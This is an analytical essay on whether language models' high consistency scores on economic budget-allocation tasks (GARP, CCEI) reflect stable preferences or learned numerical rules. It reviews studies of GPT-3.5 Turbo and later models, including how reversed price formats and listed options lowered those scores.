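# Whether language models' consistency on budget tasks comes from learned economics or from stable preferences

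## How budget tasks test whether choices are consistent

Researchers ask a language model to divide a fixed budget between two goods, then repeat the question at different prices. The answers often look like those of an agent maximising a utility function, a numerical score that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and they are more consistent than people's answers. One possible explanation is that the model reproduces rules and formulas from the economics in its training text when a task looks familiar (the learned-economics account). Another is that it has an ordering of outcomes that it keeps over time and when the wording changes (the stable-preference account).

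Experimental economists designed budget tasks for human subjects. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay, with even odds. Each round set new, randomly drawn rates for converting points into dollars. If a point in asset A returned 0.8 dollars and a point in asset B returned 0.2 dollars, putting 90 points into A and 10 into B would give an even chance of 72 dollars or 2 dollars. The price of a dollar from an asset is the inverse of its rate, so at 0.8 dollars a point, a dollar from asset A costs 1.25 points. Other versions of the task replaced the assets with money today and money in a month, with payments to oneself and to a stranger, or with meat and tomatoes.

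An agent's answers to such questions are inconsistent only when two or more of them cannot come from the same ranking of bundles (a bundle is a pair of quantities, one of each good). No single answer is a mistake by itself. For example, an agent that cares only for meat can spend everything on meat in every round and still be consistent.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Researchers compare answers using revealed preference. *GARP for Kids*, a study of children's choices, traces this method to the economist Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that one could study rational choice from observable data alone. If an agent picks one bundle when it could have afforded another, the first ranks at least as high as the second. If the second cost less, the first ranks strictly higher, assuming the agent always wants more, because it could have bought the second bundle and something extra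 with the change. Rankings also carry over from one comparison to the next. If one bundle ranks above a second, and the second ranks above a third, then the first ranks above the third.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids these chains from looping back. If bundle A ranks at least as high as bundle B, directly or through a chain, the agent must not have picked B when A was strictly cheaper.

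An agent violates consistency if it spends 100 on 20 units of the first good and 40 of the second at prices (1, 2), but spends 100 on 35 units of the first and 30 of the second at prices (2, 1).

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 40), the choice at (1, 2) | 100 | 80 |
| (35, 30), the choice at (2, 1) | 95 | 100 |

In the first round, the agent chose the first bundle when it could have bought the second for 95, so it ranked the first higher. In the second round, it chose the second bundle when it could have bought the first for 80, which reverses that ranking. The choices are inconsistent because no single ranking can place each bundle above the other.

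In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is all there is to check. In the version that Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give, three statements are equivalent. The choices satisfy GARP. Some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of each good fits every choice. And one can find, for each observation *i*, a utility level U*ᵢ* and a positive number λ*ᵢ* (roughly, what an extra unit of money is worth there) such that for every pair of observations

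U*ᵢ* ≤ U*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ* × (cost of bundle *i* at prices *j* − amount spent at *j*).

For the two choices above, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 5λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 20λ₂. Since both λ's are positive, the first implies U₂ < U₁ and the second implies U₁ < U₂, so no solution exists.

When a solution exists, the analyst can use it to build a utility function. The function's value for any bundle is the smallest result from evaluating the right-hand side of the inequality at each observation, with that bundle in place of bundle *i*. The theorem shows only that someone can construct this function from the choices afterwards. The proof does not require the agent to have consulted the function or to contain anything like it.

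### The CCEI

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single contradiction in 25 rounds is enough to fail. Most studies therefore report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, researchers ignore small savings by counting a choice as evidence of preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than *e* times the amount spent. They lower *e* from 1 until the contradictions disappear, and the CCEI is the value at which this happens.

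In the example, the first comparison rests on a bundle that cost 95 out of 100, and the second on one that cost 80. Both comparisons count at *e* = 0.97, so the loop remains. Just below 0.95 the first no longer counts, which breaks the loop even though the second would count down to 0.80. The CCEI is therefore 0.95.

Polisson and Quah (2024) explain what a CCEI of 0.95 means in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Some well-behaved utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle more than 5% cheaper. But under any well-behaved utility function, the agent could have reached the same utility for about 5% less in at least one round.

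### How easily random choices pass

A high score means little if almost any set of answers would get one. In the example, the two budget lines cross at 33⅓ units of each good. A GARP violation requires both choices to fall on the part of the line that lies inside the other budget, which is a third of each line. An agent that picked points on the lines at random would therefore violate GARP only one time in nine.

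Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced the standard check of how well a budget task detects inconsistent choices. The method simulates many agents who choose at random along each budget line. The test's power is the share of these agents who violate GARP. More budgets raise the power because each pair of crossing lines is another chance for a violation, and 25 budgets make 300 pairs. On Chen and colleagues' budgets, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP. The random choosers' average CCEI was about 0.72, so scores on those tasks should be compared with 0.72 rather than zero.

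Other designs are weaker tests. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, applied the check to two experiments with people. In an experiment on sharing money with a partner, 75% of random choosers violated GARP, compared with 9% of the real subjects. In an experiment on gambles, 91% of random choosers and 44% of the real subjects violated it. They also point out that a test whose budget lines never cross has no power, because no choices on those lines could violate GARP.

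Allowing some tolerance makes the test even easier to pass. Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 as close enough to consistent. Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, simulated random demand on three earlier data sets and found that almost 90% of it passed at that threshold, and more than 97% passed at 0.90. Andreoni and colleagues' random choosers passed much less often at 0.95, 41% of the time on one design and 20% on the other. So whether a score of 0.95 is good evidence of consistency depends on the set of budgets.

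The number of goods explains part of the difference between designs. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches one exponentially fast as goods are added. A violation requires spending to be concentrated on goods that were cheap in some other round, and random spending is rarely that concentrated when there are many goods. In their simulations, which use price variation typical of American grocery shopping, more than 90% of random choices over ten budgets pass once there are nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% pass once there are 20 goods.

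Two-good tasks, like those Chen and colleagues used, avoid this problem but have their own limit. With two goods, any violation shows up as a contradiction between two choices. A task needs at least three goods to detect an agent whose choices are consistent in pairs but form a cycle over three bundles.

A deeper worry about the benchmark is that nobody seriously thinks language models choose at random. Andreoni and colleagues point out that budgets may cross in places where real subjects never choose, so that random choosers fail often while inconsistent real subjects go undetected. One remedy, which Chen and colleagues also tried, is to build synthetic agents from choices that subjects actually made. Agents built from their human subjects' choices violated GARP at least 95% of the time. Those built from the model's choices did so only 8% to 26% of the time, depending on the type of task,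 because the model answered in nearly the same way in every run. The test is therefore fairly easy to pass for any subject that stays close to one pattern of choices.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, propose a test whose null hypothesis is random behaviour. A consumer counts as an approximate utility maximiser only if the data reject that hypothesis. This standard is stricter than failing to find a violation, but it rules out only random behaviour.

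### Echenique's objection

Echenique (2021) makes the most direct criticism of the CCEI in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Empirical papers commonly read a CCEI of 0.8 as an agent "wasting" 20% of its income. Echenique asks what the agent could have obtained for less. It cannot be the same utility in the ordinary sense, since no utility function fits the choices. If it is the same bundles, the saving depends on which prices are used. In the worked example, buying both bundles at the first round's prices costs 195 instead of 200, a saving of 5, which seems to match the score of 0.95. But buying each bundle at the other round's prices costs 175, a saving of 25. Echenique gives a similar pair of bundles and concludes that the index does not measure waste. He recommends the more careful wording in an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's note. Polisson and Quah see no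 difficulty in interpreting the index when it is worded that way.

I think the second half of Echenique's critique matters more for language models.

Echenique takes unstable preferences to be the natural general model of irrational choice. He imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Alice is plainly steadier, but at the prices Echenique chooses, both have a CCEI of 0.8.

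The score also depends on which budgets the experimenter offers. In another of his examples, an agent spends 98% of its money on the second of three goods in one round and 98% on the third in the next. Under one pair of price lists, its CCEI is about 0.2. Under another pair, which only reassigns the same prices among the goods, the same change of tastes produces no violation, so the agent gets a perfect score. Bronars's check does not detect this difference, because random choosers do equally well on both designs.

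Echenique also lists smaller defects. A single odd choice can drag the whole score down. There is no principled cut-off, and the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". The index can also equal 1 despite a violation if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that this last problem has probability zero when the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent's choices depend only on the current round and use up the budget. Echenique recommends reporting several measures side by side, including the money pump index, which estimates how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistencies.

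### What a high score leaves open

A consistent agent might pick (50, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 50) at prices (2, 1), spending 100 each time. It could not afford either bundle when it chose the other, so its choices satisfy GARP and its CCEI is 1.

One utility function that fits is log *x* + log *y*, where *x* and *y* are the quantities of the two goods. Another is the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*, which ranks each chosen bundle as high as anything else the agent could afford. If the prices change to (1, 4), the agent would buy (50, 12.5) under the first function and (100, 0) under the second. Two rounds of data are too few to tell the functions apart. Having 25 rounds rules out more functions, but Andrews notes that many may still fit any finite set of choices. He also notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a fairly limited number of budgets, and that richer tests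 are inexpensive to run on language models.

A simpler description of this agent is that it spends half its money on each good. Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, point out that this rule is equivalent to maximising log utility, and that putting everything into the cheapest asset is equivalent to maximising expected value when all the assets are equally likely to pay. Adding rounds makes the test harder for a random chooser, but an agent that follows either rule will pass on any set of budgets.

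People seem to choose by rule. Halevy and Mayraz had subjects divide a budget among two, three or six equally likely assets. The subjects chose the amounts directly in ten problems and designed an investment rule to choose them in another ten. In a final ten problems they could use either method, and about two-thirds chose the rule, even though the direct method allowed finer control. Of those, 28% used one of the two rules that correspond exactly to a utility function, while the rest used rules that match no simple utility function.

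Changing the problem shows the difference between following a rule and having a preference. Halevy and Mayraz describe an investor who buys equal quantities of every asset when prices are close together, but only the cheapest asset when prices are far apart. An economist would infer extreme risk aversion from the first set of choices alone and indifference to risk from the second alone. Each set is consistent, but a utility function fitted to one would not predict the other.

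## What language models scored, and which changes of format lowered the scores

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest budget test of a language model to date on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The model completed the 25 rounds 100 times in each of four domains (risk, time, social and food choices), which produced 10,000 answers. The researchers also put the same kinds of question to a representative sample of 347 Americans.

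The researchers told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and choose the solutions it liked most. It had to reply only with the number of points for each good, so it didn't show its working. Before the real questions, the researchers checked its understanding, for example by asking what 90 points in one asset and 10 in the other would return. It answered correctly every time.

Each person answered 100 questions, 25 in each domain, for a fee of $6. One person in 30 also received a bonus that depended on one of their answers, except in the food questions, where the bonus was a flat $50.

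### GPT-3.5 Turbo compared with people

In the standard format, the model's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 in every domain, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The gap was much wider on the strict test, which requires no GARP violations. The model passed in 95 of 100 runs for risk, 89 for time, 81 for social choices and 92 for food. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that about 61%, 79%, 52% and 43% of people passed, respectively.

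These people's scores were not unusually low for human subjects, whose average scores in earlier revealed-preference studies ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. The model was also more consistent than people by three other measures, including the money pump index. This partly addresses Echenique's complaint about relying on the CCEI alone.

The model's answers barely varied between runs, while different people made very different choices. The 100 runs are therefore more like one person tested on 100 sets of budgets than like 100 people.

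An agent can satisfy GARP while ignoring prices, for example by buying only meat. So Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher relative price always goes with a lower relative quantity and 0 if the two are unrelated. The model's average correlations were between −0.951 and −0.992, and people's were between −0.673 and −0.826.

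This test is weak because an agent can get a perfect score without changing how it divides its points. Suppose it puts 50 points into each good in every round. When one good costs twice as much as the other, the agent gets half as much of it, so the correlation is exactly −1. GPT-3.5 Turbo did adjust its split, since the preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for it correspond roughly to dividing the points in proportion to the two rates of return.

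### Reversed prices and listed options

Chen and colleagues then changed the format in two ways while keeping the same budgets. One change inverted the price statement, so the prompt said that 1.25 points in an asset returned 1 dollar instead of that 1 point returned 0.8 dollars. The other replaced the open question with a list of 11 options spaced along the budget line. Each option was a pair of final amounts, such as 72 dollars from one asset and 2 from the other, and the model had to choose the best one.

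Both changes lowered the average CCEI in all four domains.

| Domain | People, standard format | GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard format | GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed prices | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With reversed prices, the score for social choices was slightly below 0.72, the average for random choosers. 88% of the social-choice runs scored under 0.9, compared with 34% for risk and just under half for time and food.

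The response to prices also largely disappeared. The correlation was −0.053 for risk, −0.116 for time and −0.499 for food. For social choices it was 0.267, which means the model tended to give relatively more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. The model cannot simply have split the points evenly in every round, because that would have kept the CCEI at 1 and the correlation at −1.

Rounding does not explain the drop, because Chen and colleagues showed the reversed prices to two decimal places, which changes a price by at most half a percent. The model could also do the conversion. When they asked it directly what 90 points would return at 1.25 points per dollar, it correctly answered 72 dollars. It gave its allocations without showing any working, so it is unclear whether it did the same calculation when choosing.

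The results with listed options make the arithmetic explanation less plausible as a general account. Each option showed the final amounts, so the model had nothing to convert. Between 32% and 55% of runs still scored below 0.9, depending on the domain, and the price correlations weakened to between −0.497 and −0.589. The model also spent everything on one good much more often than before.

A short list of options can make even a perfect utility maximiser look slightly inconsistent, because the bundle it wants may fall between two options. But Chen and colleagues estimate that lists of the same kind lowered people's CCEI scores by only 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and lowered the model's by 0.138 more than that. Reversing the prices lowered people's scores by 0.027 and the model's by 0.127 more than that. The model scored 0.024 higher than people in the standard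 format, so either change put it more than 0.10 below them.

All these scores measure consistency within a single format, so they don't show whether the model made the same choices in both formats, which is what invariance requires.

Chen and colleagues print two sample answers that show the difference. They offered the model 0.8 dollars today or 0.2 dollars in a month for each point, and asked it to allocate its points and explain why. It allocated 75 points to today and 25 to next month, for 60 dollars now and 5 later. At the same prices in the reversed format, it allocated 40 points to today and 60 to next month, for 32 dollars now and 12 later.

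Those choices from the same budget are quite different, but they don't violate GARP, because each bundle uses exactly 100 points and GARP allows the agent to be indifferent between them. A model could therefore score a perfect 1 in each format and still choose differently whenever the format changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in the new formats also contradicted one another.

Consistency did not change when Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At the highest setting they tried, 9.8% of responses were unusable, but the rest were as consistent as before. The model's consistency and estimated preferences also stayed the same when they told it to answer as a particular kind of person: male or female, a young child or elderly, with an elementary or college education, or Asian or African American.

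### Four later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks on four later models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's large open model DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the researchers, Liu and Zhong, had also worked on the 2023 study, so this is not an independent replication.

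In their standard format, Wang and colleagues asked each model one question at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They then tested two changes separately, putting all 25 questions in one prompt and offering 21 listed options per question. Each average CCEI below comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Domain | One question at a time | All questions in one prompt | 21 options |
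|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two large models scored close to perfect throughout. The small ones scored lower even in the standard format, where Llama was less consistent than people on the risk task. When all the questions were in one prompt, Qwen's score on the risk task fell to 0.739, about what random choosers get on Chen and colleagues' budgets.

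Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less room to reason from one question to the next. But they also classify the 2023 study as using a single prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at least 0.997 there, so this can't be a problem for every older model.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that progress between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o stopped listed options from lowering scores. But they changed the list as well as the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Chen and colleagues left out the prices and listed 11 pairs of final amounts, which were different in every round. Wang and colleagues stated the prices and then listed 21 ways to split the points, from (0, 100) to (100, 0), in the same order every time, so a model could work out its split as usual and pick the nearest option. They didn't test GPT-4o on the original list, which it may well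 be able to handle. The small models' scores fell even with the easier list.

Their other variations mostly had little effect. The standard instructions in the risk task told the models to maximise their payoff. When Wang and colleagues removed the payment rule and asked for the solutions the model liked most, GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.004, which suggests that its consistency did not depend much on being told to maximise. Changing the temperature made no difference to any of the four models.

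Multiplying every return by 1,000 lowered Qwen's score from 0.980 to 0.802 for risk and from 0.994 to 0.935 for social choices. This multiplication doesn't change relative prices, so an agent with a fixed ranking of bundles would remain consistent.

A model could have scored high by copying whatever rule it used in the first few rounds, since its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would test whether the model follows the same rule when it can't see those answers.

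Wang and colleagues' second experiment also shows why a steady CCEI is not enough to establish invariance. The same four models played simple economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give to another player. Replacing the open question with listed options significantly changed the average answer in 55% of the comparisons, including some for every model. These one-off decisions have no GARP score, but the result suggests that a list can change what even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose.

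### Expert roles

The results of the two studies of expert roles conflict sharply. Wang and colleagues gave their models 14 personas: the eight demographic descriptions from the 2023 study and six occupations. The instructions for an occupation, such as mathematician, listed the job's main and supplementary tasks. Across four models and two domains, none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the CCEI.

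Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports much lower CCEIs when a model was given a specialist role. Wen assigned the roles through the standing instructions of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Two versions of a "basic" agent with no specialism had average CCEIs of 0.916 and 0.850, while the economist scored 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127.

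Several differences between the designs could have affected the scores. Wang and colleagues described a job, whereas Wen's roles came with priorities, such as biosafety and regulatory compliance for the biotechnologist. Wen also started new conversations to remove the influence of earlier ones. If that happened before every question, the agents, unlike Wang and colleagues' models, could not copy their previous answers. Wen describes the task as giving a price for each product. If that meant points per unit, it would resemble the reversed statement on which GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse, and might help to explain why even the basic agents scored so much lower than GPT-4o.

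Wen's explanation is that specialists pursue the goals of their field at the expense of economic rationality. But unusual goals do not violate GARP, so a biotechnologist who cared about safety above everything else could still pass, as long as that priority stayed the same from round to round.

The numbers are also hard to believe. Wen's table gives 88 GARP violations in 100 runs for the biotechnologist. If this means that 88 runs contained a violation, the other 12 scored 1 and contributed 0.12 to the overall average. For that average to be 0.127, the 88 runs would have to average less than 0.01, far below what even random choosers score.

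The GPT row, which Wen takes from the 2023 study, has the same problem. It lists 3 violations and an average CCEI of 0.873, but the average would be 0.97 even if three runs in 100 scored zero. Chen and colleagues' published averages for the standard format were all above 0.99. Wen also describes the basic agent in two incompatible ways, as a language model with simple instructions and as a program following simple rules.

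Andrews cites Wen's finding as evidence that roles reduce consistency. Wang and colleagues' null result deserves more weight, because it covers more models and more roles, and its scores are plausible. Some roles may still disrupt some models. To test that properly, researchers would need to give Wen's role instructions to several models on Chen and colleagues' budgets, with and without the earlier answers in view.

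### Models since 2025

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried the reversed price statement on a model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wang and colleagues always stated prices as the return on one point, and Wen did not compare two ways of stating them. Chen and colleagues reported no newer model when they summarised their work in January 2025. The lowest score in the 2023 study, 0.698, therefore applies only to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody knows whether current models would do better.

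There also seem to be no published GARP scores from budget tasks for any model released in 2026. In an August 2026 review, Andrews names three studies that apply GARP to language models: Chen and colleagues', Wen's, and a 2024 study of moral choices by Seror. The list omits Wang and colleagues' study, but it contains nothing more recent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests as "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive", so the old scores may not carry over to newer models.

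*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) bears on the question indirectly. It gives agents a limited budget to spend on tools for answering questions, and some questions require an expensive research tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used that tool in none of 115 cases when the budget was too small to cover it, and in only three when the budget was about twice what was needed. This suggests that the model responds only weakly to having more to spend, which GARP does not test.

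*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates several models' preferences over risk and return from their choices. It also checks whether those preferences have properties such as transitivity, which means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It finds that the models are coherent about economic content, but that their choices also change with features that should be economically irrelevant.

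Wording also affects newer models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions and described the same probabilities either as gains or as losses. The change of wording altered the category of recommendation in 33.4% of cases for GPT-5, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, the least stable model. The differences between the two wordings were larger than the variation from asking the same question repeatedly, and they persisted when conversational paraphrases replaced the templates.

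Wording about gains and losses may suggest what to do, however, while "1.25 points = 1 dollar" only changes the units. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) comes closest to testing a change of units on a later model. In it, GPT-4o chose between products as a shopper. Putting a product's rating on a different scale, or turning a percentage into a fraction, had almost no effect on its choices, but describing the same fact as a gain or a loss had a strong effect. That gives some reason to expect GPT-4o to cope with reversed prices. But the shopper only had to recognise the same number in another form, whereas a budget task with reversed prices also requires working out how much each point will buy.

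## The case that the consistency is learned economics

The learned-economics account could mean at least three things. A model might recall a published experiment and repeat its results. It might apply a textbook formula, such as the one for expected value. Or it might follow a simple numerical rule common in ordinary text, such as splitting a sum equally or in proportion.

A model that relies on recall should be inconsistent on experiments that nobody has published. A model that applies a formula should be consistent in any wording, as long as it can find the inputs. A model that uses a numerical rule should be consistent only while the numbers in the question have their usual meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers fit a numerical rule best, while formulas look more plausible for newer models that write out their reasoning.

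### Recalling published experiments

Language models are trained on a great deal of economics. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) use models as stand-ins for human subjects and note that the training data include most, if not all, published social science. A model may therefore just repeat results it has memorised, which would make a fragile simulation look robust.

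The budget task has a long history in that literature. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when prices were stated as the return on one point, which seems to be the more common format. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier experiments that use it and one that states prices as the points needed for one unit of return.

But copying those experiments would not have produced the model's scores. Chen and colleagues drew their prices at random, so most rounds had no published answer to copy. And human subjects in earlier studies averaged a CCEI of only 0.918, so a model that imitated them would have scored well below 0.99.

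In a 1986 survey by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, about 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 under political identities ranging from socialist to libertarian, and it judged price rises more leniently the further right its assigned politics were. To test for memorisation, they translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, plus ten more meant to change the answers. The left-right pattern largely held, though in translation GPT-4 was slightly more lenient as a "liberal" than as a "moderate".

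So the pattern does not depend on the exact wording of the shovel question, but the model could still have learned it from text, because many other sources describe what socialists and libertarians think about prices.

Their results on dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of money, are better evidence against recall. In one game from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, the chooser could take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. That study is almost certainly in the models' training data, but without further instructions the models chose quite differently from its human subjects. Llama 3 70B leaned towards selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the largest combined payoff.

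When Horton and colleagues told the models to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff, the models' choices followed the instruction with few exceptions. A single sentence can therefore make a model choose in a new and fairly consistent way.

### A rule that fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices

Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the choices of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of people, leaving out anyone with a CCEI below 0.95. The function ranks bundles by

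[α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*y*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two goods. The weight α shows how much the agent cares about the first good relative to the second. The curvature ρ shows how strongly it chases the better deal. If the weights are equal, an agent with a curvature of 1 spends everything on the cheaper good. At 0 it spends a fixed share on each good, and at very negative values it evens out the two amounts.

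| Domain | What the weight applies to | People: weight | People: curvature | GPT-3.5 Turbo: weight | GPT-3.5 Turbo: curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The larger payoff | 0.618 | 0.335 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
| Time | Money today | 0.513 | 0.981 | 0.504 | 0.466 |
| Social | Money for oneself | 0.735 | 0.330 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| Food | Meat | 0.583 | 0.386 | 0.501 | 0.491 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo made nearly the same trade-off whether it was dividing points between two risky assets, two dates, itself and a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. People's choices differed greatly between these domains. They put nearly all their points into whichever date paid more, but divided them much more evenly between the two assets. They gave their own payment almost three times the weight of a stranger's.

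The model may have been responding to the numbers and mostly ignoring what they stood for. That is a simpler explanation than that it cared about all these things in the same way, which would be a strange coincidence. The rule described next is an inference from Chen and colleagues' estimates, and they do not propose it themselves.

The rule is to split the points in proportion to the two rates of return. To see why it fits, start with the share of points that an agent with this utility function spends on the first good:

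share = *g* / ((*p*₁/*p*₂)^*r* + *g*), where *r* = ρ/(1 − ρ) and *g* = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ))

If α and ρ are both one half, then *r* and *g* are both 1, and the share is *p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). Since a price is the inverse of a rate, the share equals the first good's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. An agent that splits its points in proportion to the rates therefore chooses as if it were maximising √*x* + √*y*.

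At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule puts 80 points into the first good. The fitted functions put in about 80 for risk, 78 for time, 83 for social choices and 79 for food. The match is not exact. The time curvature of 0.466 is reliably below one half, since the standard errors are 0.004 or less. Rounding might explain some of the gap. In the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print for these rates, the model gave 75 points to today, 80 to itself and 70 to meat.

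The model's stated reasons for those answers don't explain them. Its stated reason for giving itself 80 points was to "maximize my return", but giving itself all 100 would have done that. One of its stated reasons for favouring meat was that meat "is more expensive", although meat cost a quarter as much as tomatoes in this task. The split between the two foods seems to have come from the rates, and the explanation from general knowledge about groceries.

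Textbook formulas fit these choices less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo could calculate an expected return, and correctly gave 37 dollars for a 90–10 split at these rates. Putting everything into the better asset would have raised that to 40 dollars, but the model's fitted preferences imply a split of about 80–20, which returns 34 dollars on average. It also didn't follow Cobb–Douglas, the standard utility function in introductory courses, under which a consumer spends a fixed share of the budget on each good whatever the prices.

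### The same rule with reversed prices

Suppose one point buys either 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second. A model that follows the proportional rule spends 75 points on the first good and 25 on the second, which buys the bundle (225, 25).

In the reversed format, the prompt would list a price of a third of a point per unit for the first good and 1 point per unit for the second. An agent that splits its points in proportion to those prices spends 25 on the first good and 75 on the second, so it gets 75 units of each.

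| Rule | Points spent | Bundle | Utility function it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the rates | 75 and 25 | (225, 25) | √*x* + √*y* |
| Half on each good | 50 and 50 | (150, 50) | log *x* + log *y* |
| In proportion to the reversed prices | 25 and 75 | (75, 75) | the smaller of *x* and *y* |
| Everything on the cheaper good | 100 and 0 | (300, 0) | *x* + *y* |

Splitting points in proportion to the reversed prices always buys equal amounts of the two goods. The relative quantities then do not respond to prices, and small random errors would leave the correlation between relative quantities and prices close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average correlations with reversed prices were close to zero on the risk and time tasks.

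Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model falls back on the midpoint when the price format is unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things. They call their conjectures speculative and mention other possible causes, such as biases in the training data. But a strict 50-50 split does not fit the price correlations, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

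An agent that strictly follows any one rule in the table maximises a utility function and passes GARP. The model's lower CCEI scores must therefore come from errors or from switching between rules, so misapplying the proportional rule cannot fully explain them either.

Switching can cause a violation even when each answer looks sensible. Suppose an agent misapplies the proportional rule at rates of 3 and 1, and buys (75, 75). In the next round, the rates are 2.4 and 1.2, and the agent converts the prices correctly, puts two-thirds of its points into the first good and buys (160, 40). That bundle would have cost about 93 points in the first round, and (75, 75) would have cost about 94 in the second. In each round, the agent could have bought the other bundle for less than it spent, so its choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of about 0.94.

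The sample answers for reversed prices look like this kind of mixture. All three use the same budget, for which the correct proportional split is 80–20.

- For food, the model gave 80 points to meat and 20 to tomatoes, which is the correct proportional split.
- For social choices, it kept all 100 points for itself.
- For time, it gave 40 points to today and 60 to next month, which is between an equal split and the 20–80 that the misapplied rule would give.

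This evidence is thin because only one answer per domain is printed, and the researchers asked for reasons when they collected those answers but not in the real rounds. The rules also don't explain the social choices as a whole. None of them would lead a model to buy a larger quantity of the more expensive good, so mixing them at random would not produce the positive correlation that Chen and colleagues found.

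When the options are listed, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on another common phrase, "all or nothing", and picks the first or last option, which are the two ends of the budget line. The data fit this idea better, since the model spent everything on one good much more often when it had a list. This habit would still pass GARP if the model always picked the same end, but not if it switched between the ends without regard to price.

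Another result suggests that √*x* + √*y* does not describe a preference over outcomes. In practice questions for the list format, Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose between (40, 10) and (72, 2). It chose (40, 10) in the printed answers for time, social choices and food. But √*x* + √*y* is about 9.5 for (40, 10) and 9.9 for (72, 2), and the functions fitted to those three domains also rank (72, 2) higher. So the functions that describe how the model divides points make the wrong prediction when it chooses between final amounts. The model may simply have preferred the more balanced pair, or the one that came first.

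### More advanced models, more human-like preferences

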